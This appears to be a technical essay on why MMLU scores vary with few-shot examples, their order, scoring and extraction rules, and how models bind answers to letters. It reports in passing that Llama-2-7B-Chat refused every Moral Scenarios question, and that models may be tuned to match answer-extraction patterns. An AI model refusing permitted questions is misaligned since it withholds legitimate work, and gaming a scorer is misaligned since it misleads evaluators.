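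Their result only partly applies to MMLU. They did not test MMLU, and the answers in their multiple-choice tasks were the texts of the options, not letters. The effect also varied widely between tasks, which their averages don't show. In the most extreme case they report, random answers in the examples lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on a set of financial phrases.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports much larger effects for classification. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each percentage point of examples with wrong labels, which implies a drop of about 31 points if every label were wrong. On a hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels. Where labels made little difference, the model often performed barely better than chance. A small effect can therefore mean that the model could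 not use the examples at all, and including such tasks in an average makes labels look less important.

Model size also matters. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) consistently swapped the labels in the examples, for instance marking positive reviews as negative. Large models could follow the swap and so score below chance, while small ones stayed closer to what they had learned in pretraining. GPT-3 models fell to chance but no lower. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that instruction tuning weakened the ability to follow swapped labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models shown swapped labels on two sentiment tasks gave the swapped answer about 52% of the time, which is close to guessing between two labels. The small losses Min and colleagues found may therefore not hold for larger models,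 especially when the wrong answers follow a consistent pattern.

Alzahrani and colleagues included the MMLU test question itself among the worked examples. With the correct answer shown in a five-shot prompt, ten of the 11 models scored at least 80%, and most scored above 90%. Llama-2-7B scored only 63.8%, and a lack of knowledge can't explain its errors, because the prompt contained the answers. Since every answer is available, k is 1 in the formula, which makes b about 0.52. Copying an answer from the prompt is a different task from recalling one, so this value does not apply to the ordinary test, but it shows how often a weak model can fail to give an available answer under letter scoring.

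When the prompt showed a wrong answer to the test question, seven of the 11 models scored below chance. Yi-34B, the best model in the study, fell from 76.4% to 37.4%. Models therefore use the answers in examples when they are relevant to the test question. Random answers in ordinary examples may barely lower scores because the five example questions, though from the same subject, are rarely relevant to the test question.

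In another experiment in the same paper, Alzahrani and colleagues arranged the examples so that the correct answer always had the same letter. This lowered scores by only about 1.4 points on average, compared with the ordinary five-shot scores in the appendix for the same three subjects (college chemistry, college mathematics and global facts). The largest drop on this comparison was for Llama-2-7B with every example answered A, from 33.3% to 22.0%, or 34 of the 300 questions. The paper reports drops of 12 to 28 points, but these overstate the effect because they compare scores on the three subjects, which are much harder than average, with scores on the whole test.

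Even so, letter patterns could matter in MMLU's standard examples, because in some subjects the example answers are spread very unevenly across the four letters. In High School Statistics, four of the five examples have the answer D, which is also correct for 47% of the test questions. In Elementary Mathematics, four of the five have the answer B, which is correct for only 26%. A model that always chose the most common letter in the examples would score well above chance in statistics without knowing the subject, and about chance in mathematics.

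### The same examples in a different order

The order of the worked examples could greatly change an early model's accuracy, which would be unlikely if the examples conveyed only the layout and the subject. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models four examples of film reviews labelled positive or negative, in all 24 possible orders. Some orders produced over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is chance on this task. Most of the failing prompts made a model give one label far too often. Correcting for that bias raised accuracy, but large differences between orders remained.

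No order of the examples suited every model. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 but 51.6% with the next size down. Larger models' scores varied less across orders on some tasks, but not on all. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on the film reviews and 7.3 points when distinguishing subjective sentences from objective ones.

Verma found a similarly large effect on MMLU with a much newer model. Qwen3-8B answered the same 1,000 questions with the same five examples in five different orders:

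| Order of the examples | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (source order) | 35.8 |
| 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 | 51.0 |
| 4, 3, 2, 5, 1 | 48.0 |
| 5, 2, 4, 1, 3 | 69.8 |
| 5, 3, 4, 1, 2 | 68.9 |

The 34-point range is far too large to be due to chance. Most testers would have kept the source order and reported the lowest of the five scores. Verma does not explain the low scores or report whether they came from wrong answer letters or unreadable replies. Five of the 120 possible orders also give little evidence of the typical effect, even for this model.

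Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a better idea of what is typical in *Order Matters*. They tested 15 models on 500 MMLU questions with ten sets of eight examples, each in ten orders. For 14 of the models, the standard deviation across orders was between 0.7 and 1.9 points. It was 1.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and 0.7 for Qwen2.5-7B, a predecessor of Verma's model. With a standard deviation of 1 point, five random orders would usually span 2 or 3 points, not 34.

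Even these small effects are partly due to chance. On a 500-question test, if changing the order randomly altered whether one answer in ten was marked correct, scores would vary with a standard deviation of about 1 point, even if no order were better overall.

Gemma-3-27B was the exception, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points across orders and 9.3 across sets of examples. For the other 14 models, choosing different examples had about the same effect as reordering them, with standard deviations of 0.9 to 2.5 points. On four text-classification tasks in the same study, Gemma-3-27B's standard deviation across orders was never more than 1 point. Its sensitivity was therefore specific to MMLU or to the way the study posed the questions, and the model's size did not prevent it. Verma's result may be another exception.

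### Why some evaluators leave the examples out

OpenAI tests its chat models without worked examples. In the notes to *simple-evals*, its public testing code, the company describes few-shot prompts as "carryovers from evaluating base models" and from models that were worse at following instructions. A base model has to infer from the prompt that a letter should come next, whereas a chat model can follow an instruction to give one. *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from the RLHF Book, also links few-shot prompts to the period when testers worked with base models. In that period, examples with intermediate steps could lead a model to reason before it answered.

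OpenAI's other reason is that a short, plain instruction better reflects how people use the models, since users rarely put five solved exam questions before their own. OpenAI instructs the model to solve the problem and lets it reason in writing before it answers. With this method, GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% on MMLU and o3 92.9%.

The small gains of the tuned models in Alzahrani and colleagues' study support leaving the examples out, as does Qwen3-14B's loss. Leaving them out also removes any effect of their order and letter pattern. But OpenAI's method also has the model write out its reasoning, which can help it work out an answer it could not recall at once, and the score then depends on the rule used to find the answer in the reply. The difference between such a score and a five-shot letter score therefore does not measure what the examples contribute.

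Leaving out the examples hides knowledge that base models can use, and it can distort comparisons with their tuned versions. Without examples, the chat version of Llama-2-13B beats the base version by 1.0 point, which could look like knowledge gained from the extra training, but with five examples the base version leads by 1.5 points.

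## How much depends on the rule that reads the answer?

One model's MMLU score can differ by 15 points between scoring rules that both work as intended. Two rules can even grade the same written reply differently.

### One question under seven rules

Here is an invented question:

```
Which part of the body makes insulin?
A. wall of the stomach
B. the liver
C. the left kidney
D. the pancreas
Answer:
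```

Suppose a chat model's next-token probabilities are 0.35 for "The", 0.20 for A, 0.12 for B, 0.05 for C and 0.03 for D, with the rest spread over other tokens. If the model writes out a reply, it starts with "The", the most likely token. The full reply might be "The stomach (A) makes acid, but insulin comes from the pancreas. The answer is D."

Other rules score the text of the options. Suppose the tester uses these rules and removes the list of options from the prompt, which changes the probabilities. "Wall of the stomach" now has four tokens with a log-likelihood of −1.0 each, and "the pancreas" has two with −1.5 each, where values closer to zero mean more probable text. The liver and the kidney score lower than both on every measure.

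| Rule | Choice | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable of the four letters | A | Wrong |
| First generated token, which must be a letter | None | Wrong |
| First answer letter anywhere in the reply | A | Wrong |
| Letter after "the answer is" | D | Correct |
| Option text, total log-likelihood | D (−3.0 against −4.0) | Correct |
| Option text, average per token | A (−1.0 against −1.5) | Wrong |
| Option text, average per character | A (−0.21 against −0.25) | Wrong |

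Letter scoring picks A even though the model's written answer is D. The four letters have a combined probability of only 0.40, so letter scoring compares the answers the model would give if it opened with a letter, which it usually doesn't. The second rule also marks the question wrong, but only because it cannot extract an answer.

The total log-likelihood favours short options because every extra token adds another negative number. Averaging over tokens removes that penalty and reverses the result here. None of these rules is absurd, and testers have used versions of most of them on MMLU.

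### Three programs for the same test

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's public ranking noticed that its top model, LLaMA, scored much lower on MMLU there than in the paper that introduced it. To find out why, Hugging Face ran eight open base models through three programs, all with five worked examples. One was adapted from the original code by MMLU's authors. The others were HELM, from Stanford, and the LM Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit EleutherAI, which supplied the ranking's scores. The results, in percent, were:

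| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

The original code used letter scoring. HELM had the model generate text and gave credit only if the text matched the correct letter. The Harness compared the log-likelihoods of full answers (the letter and the option's text). The prompts also differed slightly. HELM and the Harness both put "Question:" before each question. HELM also added a space to the opening line, while the Harness put "Choices:" above the options and left out the line naming the subject.

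LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by 7.8 points under the original code but trailed it by 3.9 under the Harness. The Harness also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 38 points to 19, by lowering the strong models' scores and raising those of the weakest. Falcon-7B scored at chance under letter scoring but 10 points above chance under the Harness, a difference too large to be luck on 14,000 questions. So the model could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, although it may have done so partly from their wording.

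HELM's scores differed from the original code's by at most 2.4 points, and the scoring rule can't explain all of that difference. HELM gave the higher score for five of the eight models. That would be impossible if both programs had sent the same prompts and read the same tokens, because a letter that is the most probable of all tokens is also the most probable of the four answer letters. The small differences in the prompts may explain the higher scores, or the order of the worked examples, which Hugging Face says can vary between programs.

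Hugging Face considers choosing the program that gives the highest average score, since that would reveal the most capability. It says this would favour the original code, but HELM has the highest average in the table, at 42.6%, compared with 42.3% for the original code and 40.2% for the Harness. Comparing averages also obscures the fact that three of the four weakest models score highest on the Harness. The Harness's developers eventually rewrote its MMLU test to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model on the ranking with the new version.

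### The same prompt with different scoring

Because the three programs also used different prompts, their results can't show how much the scoring rule matters by itself. Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Metrics*, kept the prompt design the same and compared four ways of scoring. They tested four open base models on MMLU without worked examples. Their full answers, like the Harness's, included the letter as well as the text (scores in percent):

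| Model | Letter scoring | Full answer, total | Full answer, per token | Full answer, per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 42.6 | 38.2 | 37.7 | 36.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 53.1 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 47.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8 | 58.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 66.5 | 65.8 | 62.8 | 61.4 |

The choice of rule moved each model's score by 5 to 9 points, but all four rules ranked the models in the same order. The effect was larger in Hugging Face's comparison, where LLaMA-65B lost 15 points. The two studies' models and prompts differ too much to show why.

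Adjusting for length lowered every score, though it is meant to make scoring fairer. This is probably because the options were already in the prompt. Once a model has produced "D.", it can copy the rest of option D from the list, so those tokens have log-likelihoods near zero and almost all of the total comes from the letter. Dividing that total by the answer's length brings long answers closest to zero, which favours them whether or not they are correct.

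The per-character version exists because models split text into tokens differently. Pimentel and colleagues point out that two models could give exactly the same probability to every text and still get different per-token averages. Their per-character averages would be the same.

Letter scoring doesn't give the highest score on every test. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, Llama-2-70B scored 25.1% with letter scoring and 50.8% with total log-likelihoods. A tester who saw only the letter score could conclude that the model knew almost no medicine. On HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending to a description, adjusting for length in characters raised the same model's score from 64.8% to 83.8%.

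### Looking for the letter in the wrong place

Verma measured a score of 21.1% for Qwen3-14B using letter scoring at the first position after a chat template. The same model scored 75.8% with letter scoring on a plain five-shot prompt, and its written answers scored over 75% with the template. The low score therefore came from combining letter scoring with the template.

A tester who sees a score that low can at least tell that something is wrong. When Verma repeated the comparison between written answers and letter scoring with a chat template, the gap was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points for Mistral-7B. The Llama gap is more dangerous than a very low score because a score 12.6 points too low looks like an ordinary score from a weaker model. The plan for these repeats specified 500 questions, so the Mistral gap is about eight questions and may be due to chance.

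Verma did not isolate why the gaps differ so much. His suggested explanations include where each template leads the model to put its answer, how the tokenizer splits the letters, and how each company trained its model after pretraining. Until someone separates these, a tester can't correct a score from a badly matched rule by adding a fixed number of points, and can only score the model again with a rule that fits its template.

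A single space can cause a smaller version of the same problem. The software that splits text into tokens treats "D" and "D" with a space before it as different tokens, numbered 35 and 423 in Llama 3.1. The scorer should look for the token that includes the space if the prompt ends with "Answer:", and for the bare letter if the prompt already has a space after the colon. Published studies and testing programs use both conventions.

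*Mind the Gap* (2025) tests 15 open models on MMLU without worked examples, scoring the answer letter both as a bare token and as a token that includes the preceding space. Every model scored higher with the space included. The gains ranged from 0.1 points for Mistral-7B to 2.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, with a median of 0.7, and 13 of the 15 were statistically significant. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct came first with the bare letter, at 82.3% to Qwen2.5-72B's 81.9%, but Qwen came first with the joined token, at 83.2% to 82.6%. The much larger effect in the paper's summary, up to 11%, comes from HellaSwag.

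The joined token probably works better because it is the usual way to split "Answer: D", so models see it more often in training. A test with numbers instead of letters for the options supports the idea that the token itself matters. The tokenizer always separated the space from the digit, so both conventions led to the same token, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.2% with each.

Worked examples reduced the effect only a little. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain from the joined token was 2.5 points without examples and 1.9 with five. When the model reasoned before answering, the gain fell to 0.5 points and was no longer significant, presumably because the reasoning had already determined the letter. The largest gain for this model, 3.5 points, came with a layout that put the options before the question, which itself lowered the model's score by about 16 points.

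The space also affected calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For Gemma-3-4B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 7.4 points with the bare letter and 1.7 with the letter joined to the space.

### First letters and written answers

Even when the scorer checks the right token, the most probable letter may differ from the answer the model writes. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They gave six instruction-tuned models MMLU questions without worked examples and told them to reply with a single letter. A language model trained separately as a classifier then read the replies.

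| Model | Questions where the two differ (%) | Score from written answers (%) | Score from first letters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

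The scores differ much less than the answers do. The two methods gave different answers for Llama-2-7B-Chat on more than half the questions, but its scores were only 6 points apart. On many of these questions both answers were wrong, and on the rest sometimes one method was right and sometimes the other. Similar scores are therefore poor evidence that two scoring rules extract the same answers from a model.

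Every model scored lower when graded on first letters than on written answers, but the size of the drop varied between models. Llama-2-13B-Chat trailed the first version of Mistral-7B-Instruct by 4.4 points when graded on written answers and by 11.0 points when graded on first letters.

Letter scoring need not do this badly on instruction-tuned models. In the study by Alzahrani and colleagues, each of the three tuned Llama-2 models scored about 5.5 points higher with letter scoring and no examples than it did here with written answers. The comparison is loose because the two studies differ in several ways, but it suggests that the main problem was asking a model for a conversational reply and then reading only the first token.

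Scoring written answers has problems too. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every question in MMLU's Moral Scenarios subject, where the model has to judge whether described actions are wrong, so its written answers earned no credit there. Letter scoring still assigned it a choice on each question. The refusals came from safety training and don't show whether the model could have answered.

Wang and colleagues also found that a model's most probable first letter can simply repeat the answer letter from an example. On a set of opinion-poll questions, they showed Llama-2-70B-Chat a dummy question with the placeholder options "Option 1", "Option 2" and "Option 3", followed by "Answer: C". The most probable first letter was then C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt had an instruction to start with a letter and no example. The written answers were spread more evenly over the options,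 so the example had less influence on them.

*Look at the Text* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by making many small changes to the questions. Written answers changed less than first-token choices, except in Mistral, whose first letters matched its written answers and were about as stable. Some of the prompt sensitivity found with letter scoring may therefore come from the scoring method. All the models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier.

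### Finding the answer in a written reply

Once a model has written a reply, an extraction rule has to find the answer in it. Verma isolated this step on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems with numerical answers. He had Qwen3-8B answer every problem once, saved the replies, and scored the same text with three rules:

- Taking the last number in the reply gave 90.4%.
- Taking the number after a marker that normally precedes the final answer gave 87.9%.
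- Looking for phrases such as "answer is", or for an equals sign near the end, gave 54.6%.

The second rule was strict and missed correct answers that the model had put somewhere other than after the marker. The third was looser and often took a number from the middle of the working as the answer. Both errors can also occur with MMLU replies. For example, a rule that accepts the first capital A as an answer could mistake the first word of a reply that begins "A good way to start is..." for a choice of option A.

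The tester also decides how long the reply may be. In another of Verma's experiments on GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens, which cut off every reply, and 93.2% with a limit of 1,024. Eight tokens are plenty for a bare MMLU letter, but both that limit and the 24-token limit in Mehta's study are too short for a model that explains its answer first. With its reasoning mode switched on, Qwen3-8B used up a limit of 256 tokens on reasoning alone and scored 8.4%.

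Newer models can still be marked wrong on MMLU questions because of how their answers are extracted. Nikolić and colleagues tested Qwen3.6, a 2026 model, with a five-shot prompt that asked for only the final choice and included examples answered with bare letters. Qwen3.6 still began to reason in its replies, even with its reasoning mode off. The researchers read the replies and found that the model could generally identify the correct answer, but the extraction rule often failed to find it, so the question counted as wrong. The uncompressed model behaved the same way, so compression was not the cause. Devstral, the other model in the study, followed the format.

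The effect was strong enough to distort comparisons between versions of Qwen3.6. Normally, the more a compressed model's predictions depart from the original's, the worse it does. Across all 28 compressed versions, this held for the average score on the other tests (a rank correlation of −0.72). On MMLU, however, versions that had changed more tended to score higher (+0.39). Nikolić and colleagues don't explain the reversal. Perhaps heavy compression made some versions less likely to reason and more likely to give the bare letter, in which case damage to the model would have raised its score on a test of knowledge.

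Better extraction rules help, but they also need checking. For the opinion-poll questions, Wang and colleagues labelled about 2,000 replies by hand and compared several ways of reading them. Matching text patterns identified the answer correctly in 55% of replies. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was correct for 35% with no examples and 72% with four. It reached 96% after training on 80 labelled replies and 99% after training on 1,000. Many of these poll replies were refusals, which are harder to classify than a typical MMLU answer, so error rates for MMLU should be lower.

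*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025) compares extraction methods with the judgement of human readers on multiple-choice questions. The usual methods often understate what models can do, and language models used as extractors make systematic errors. The paper also describes a trade-off between strict format instructions, which make replies easier to read, and freedom to write, which can help a model reason its way to the answer. One way to get both is to let the model write freely, then send its reply back to it with "Answer:" at the end, so that it only has to add a letter.

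### Format failures and misread answers

When the scoring rule finds no answer in a reply, either the rule or the model may be at fault. If the model writes "The pancreas makes insulin, so D", a person can see that it chose D, so the rule has failed. If the model discusses all four options and never picks one, the model has failed to commit to an answer. Both cases lower the score equally.

The b in the first section's formula, the chance that a known answer comes out in a readable form, therefore combines how often the model states its choice clearly with how often the rule recognises a clear statement. If a model arrives at the right option on 85% of questions and states its choice clearly 95% of the time, and the rule recognises 60% of clear statements, the score is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.60, or about 48%. A human reader would have given it 81%. Unclear statements lower the score by about 4 points,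 and the rule's failure to recognise some of the clear ones lowers it by another 32.

Qwen3.6 falls between these cases. It did not follow a clear instruction to give only its final choice, and a test of instruction following could fairly penalize that. But people could usually tell from the reply that it had the right answer, so the zero is a scoring error for MMLU's stated purpose.

Testers can tell the cases apart by reading a sample of the replies that the rule could not parse, along with some that it could, because a loose rule's mistakes appear only among the replies it parsed. They can also report how often extraction failed. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) report this rate in *Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models* for a translated version of MMLU scored from written replies. For most of their models, extraction failed less than 0.8% of the time,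 too rarely to matter much.

There may be exceptions behind the word "most", however. One of their versions of Llama-2-7B scored 17.2% in Swahili, well below the 25% expected from guessing. That would be hard to explain if nearly all its replies had contained a readable letter. A failure rate for each model would be more useful than a general assurance, because extraction errors distort a comparison most when they affect only some of the models.

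When fixed text patterns are used to extract answers, developers can also raise a model's score without teaching it anything about the subjects. *xFinder* (2024), which proposes a language model trained to extract answers, warns that some models may adapt their replies to the formats that common patterns match. Such a model would score higher than an equally knowledgeable one that phrased its answers differently.

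## How does a model turn an answer into a letter?

A model can identify the right option and still give the wrong letter. Linking an option to its letter is a separate step, called symbol binding, that requires no knowledge of subjects like law or virology. A model that can't do this will perform near chance under letter scoring, however much it has learned about the subject.

### Reordering the options

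If a model binds letters to answers, its letter should change when the options move. A model that answers D when "the pancreas" is option D should answer A when "the pancreas" moves to option A. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate describe a case where GPT-3 failed to do this. It answered A when the options were pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and still answered A when they reversed the list, which made French beans option A.

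To measure binding, they showed the model each question with its four options in all 24 possible orders. They recorded the share of orders in which the model chose the option text it picked most often. A model that always picks the same text scores 100%, even if the text is wrong, so the measure doesn't depend on knowledge. A model that always answers A scores 25%, because each text is option A in six of the 24 orders.

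On 100 science questions, GPT-2 and two other models scored close to 25%, the lowest possible score. They probably chose the same letter almost every time, whatever order the answers were in. The paper calls 25% the random baseline, but a model that picked at random would score about 35%, because one of the four answers would usually come up more often than the others.

GPT-3 did better, though only about half as well as Codex and the largest InstructGPT. OpenAI made both by training GPT-3 further, Codex on computer code and InstructGPT on instructions and human feedback. Jurassic-1 scored below GPT-3 despite having 178 billion parameters, so size alone did not ensure good binding. Worked examples made the models more consistent, especially GPT-3. This may partly explain why its MMLU score rose with examples.

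Binding made a large difference to accuracy. This table compares letter scoring with the best of three versions of cloze scoring, all with five worked examples (scores in percent):

| Test | GPT-3, cloze | GPT-3, letters | Codex, cloze | Codex, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 57.4 | 41.4 | 65.6 | 83.0 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 76.4 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 97.4 |
| RACE-m (reading) | 57.2 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 89.2 |

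On OpenBookQA, the extra training on code raised the cloze score by 8 points and the letter score by 42. Python files contain little school science, so most of the 42 points must come from better use of what GPT-3 had already learned. Robinson and colleagues suggest that code helps because programs constantly use a short name or number to refer to an item in a list. But training on code isn't enough by itself, since a version of GPT-2 trained on code matched answers to letters no better than GPT-2 itself.

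On MMLU without worked examples, Codex scored 62.1% when answering with letters and 49.5% with cloze scoring. Binding, or matching an answer to its letter, doesn't account for the whole gap, because letter prompts also let a model compare the options. But cloze scoring understates the ability of a model that binds well, such as Codex, and letter scoring understates the ability of one that binds poorly, such as GPT-3.

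### Questions that need no knowledge

A more direct test of binding is to ask questions whose answers are already in the prompt. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) asked three sizes of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model which of four lettered options matched a given fragment of text, such as "concent". Only the largest, with 70 billion parameters, did better than chance. The smaller models, with 1 and 7 billion, had picked up from the prompt that A, B, C or D should come next, but they divided their probability evenly among the four letters.

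The 7-billion-parameter model also scored 26% on MMLU when judged by letters and 32% when judged by the text of the options. Like Falcon-7B in Hugging Face's comparison, it could tell right options from wrong ones to some extent, but almost none of that ability showed in the letters it chose. The largest model scored higher when judged by letters (68%) than by the text of the options (65%).

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) built a similar test from colours in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*. A typical prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists yellow, grey, blue and pink as lettered options. When the prompt had no options, every model wrote the correct colour every time, so any errors on the lettered version were failures to handle the format.

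The colour test put the correct answer in each of the four positions and used three sets of labels (A to D, the digits 1 to 4, and the letters Q, Z, R and X). Many of the open models from 2024, most of them with 8 billion parameters or fewer, had perfect or nearly perfect scores even with their worst set of labels, but scored far lower on MMLU. A complete inability to bind letters therefore can't explain these models' errors on MMLU. But the colour test has one-word options and no doubt about the answer, so a model could pass it and still make binding errors when the options are long or several seem plausible.

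Wiegreffe and colleagues ran the same test on copies of Olmo 7B saved at different points in training, which showed when the model learned to bind. Accuracy rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while scores on harder tests were still poor. If the earlier copies could also repeat a colour from the prompt, a multiple-choice test before that point would have measured almost none of what Olmo knew.

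In the copies that failed, the scores for the four letters were almost the same. After 100,000 steps, the right letter usually scored highest, but only by a small margin, which kept growing with further training. Even in the finished model, the margins were small on the harder tests, including for questions it got right, so a slight preference for one letter can change the answer.

### Where the letter forms

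Researchers have also tried to find where in a model the letter appears. Each layer includes attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. The final layer's internal numbers at the last token of the prompt determine the probabilities of A, B, C and D.

Lieberum and colleagues studied the largest Chinchilla model on six MMLU subjects in which it did well. The model's final score for each answer letter is essentially a sum of contributions from all its components, so they could calculate how much each component raised the correct letter's score above the average of the four. Forty-five components, including 32 of the model's 5,120 attention heads, supplied 80% of the total positive contribution.

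A component can contribute to the sum without being necessary, so they also intervened, using a method called activation patching:

1. They ran the model on two questions with different correct letters, say B and D.
2. They saved the outputs of the 45 components on the question with answer D.
3. They ran the question with answer B again, replacing those 45 outputs with the saved ones.
4. They checked whether the model now answered D.

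The patched model usually gave the second question's letter, with most of the accuracy it would have had if asked that question directly. So the 45 components together carry most of the information about which letter to give.

Some of the heads, which the paper calls "correct letter" heads, copy information from the correct letter in the list of options. A model of this kind reads from left to right, so it processes the B in "B. 76" before the 76, and the numbers stored at that B can't describe the option. The information about which letter to copy must therefore come from somewhere else. Preliminary evidence points to an earlier set of heads that bring information from the text of the correct option to the end of the prompt.

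The intervention doesn't show where Chinchilla stores its knowledge or how it decides which option is right. It can also mislead, because other components sometimes compensate when one is altered. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when Lieberum and colleagues patched them one at a time, and they found no satisfying explanation. The heads also seem partly tied to the usual labels. A simplified description of them, worked out on A to D, recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance when the labels were random capital letters. With the digits 1 to 4, Chinchilla performed poorly even without intervention.

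Wiegreffe and colleagues patched whole layers in newer models. They took a question that the model answered correctly both when the right answer was at A and when it was at B. They copied the numbers at the last token after a given layer from the B version into the same place in the A version, then let the remaining layers run. If the model now answered B, the choice of B was already present at that layer. In the instruction-tuned Olmo 7B, which has 32 layers, the answer switched decisively at layer 24, and a single attention head caused most of the switch.

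They also converted the numbers at each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. The correct letter only began to stand out a couple of layers after layer 24. When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and a small Qwen model first raised the probabilities of A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the correct set only in later layers. This late switch may be why some models have trouble with unusual labels.

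This experiment covered only questions the model answered correctly in both orders, so it describes only successful binding. It also replaced numbers only at the last token, so it would miss a choice the model had made earlier in the prompt. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) looked for such a choice in Llama-3.2-3B and the 2025 model Qwen3-8B. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the model's answer from its internal numbers at one point in the prompt.

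At the line break after the last option, before "Answer:", a probe could already identify which option the model would choose. To find out whether the probe was detecting the option's letter or its position in the list, Wong and colleagues randomly reassigned the letters and kept the option texts in the same order. At the line break, the probe could still identify the chosen option's position but not its letter. In the late layers near "Answer:", the reverse was true. The models seem to choose an option first and find its letter later.

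A probe can detect information that a model never uses, so Wong and colleagues added patching experiments, which also supported the two stages. But they used easy questions, taken from a version of the colour task and a school science set. Their results don't show how many MMLU errors arise in the second stage, after the model has chosen the right answer. That figure would be the closest thing to a direct measurement of binding failure on MMLU.

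### What a favourite letter does to the score

When a model is unsure, it may favour one letter, and its score then depends on the answer key. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers, always gives the right letter for them, and answers A to everything else:

| Share of the other questions with answer A | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 15% | 66% |
| 25% | 70% |
| 35% | 74% |
| 100% | 100% |

The model's stored knowledge is the same in every row. If it defaults to A when it hasn't stored the answer, the guessing rate g in the first section's formula changes from 0.25 to the share of those questions whose answer is A. If that share is 35% and the share for D is 15%, a model with the same knowledge that defaults to D will score 8 points lower. Scores on single subjects are the most affected. In High School Statistics, where D is correct for 47% of the questions, a model that has stored 40%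 of the answers and otherwise outputs D would score about 68%, compared with 55% on a balanced key.

Alzahrani and colleagues tested real models in this way by moving the correct answer to the same position in every MMLU question. These are some of their scores without worked examples, in percent:

| Model | Original order | All A | All B | All C | All D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.8 | 66.4 | 30.4 | 36.3 | 23.4 |
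| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 46.4 | 30.8 | 69.4 | 50.1 | 28.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6 | 52.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 60.4 |
| Yi-6B | 61.1 | 62.5 | 64.4 | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 65.4 | 56.5 | 67.4 | 69.9 | 66.5 |
| Yi-34B | 73.4 | 66.2 | 75.2 | 78.1 | 73.9 |

When every correct answer is placed at A, Llama-2-7B rises from last of the 11 models to first, narrowly ahead of Yi-34B. Its chat version is biased toward B, so instruction tuning shifted the bias to a different letter without removing it. Larger models are not always less sensitive to answer position, as Yi-34B's scores span 12 points across the four positions, compared with about 6 for Yi-6B.

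On the ordinary test, much of this cancels out. Yi-34B's average over the four positions is 73.3%, almost exactly its usual score, and Llama-2-7B's is 39.1%, compared with its usual 41.8%. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same for a test of teaching knowledge. Some models avoided D, but their averages over four positions were very close to their scores from a single run with a roughly balanced answer key.

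### A letter or a position?

Moving the correct answer to the top of the list also gives it the letter A, so the table can't show whether Llama-2-7B is biased toward the letter or the first position. A tester can separate the two by relabeling the list, for example as B, D, A, C from top to bottom. A bias toward the letter A would then move to the third line, while a bias toward the first position would stay on the top line.

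Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested whether GPT-3.5-turbo favors certain letters or certain positions. Like Alzahrani and colleagues, they measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the four answer letters. On MMLU this was 5.5 points with normal labels, 5.1 with shuffled labels, and 1.0 when they removed the labels and had the model write out the option. They conclude that the bias comes mainly from a preference for certain letters, and that preferences for positions are weaker and less regular.

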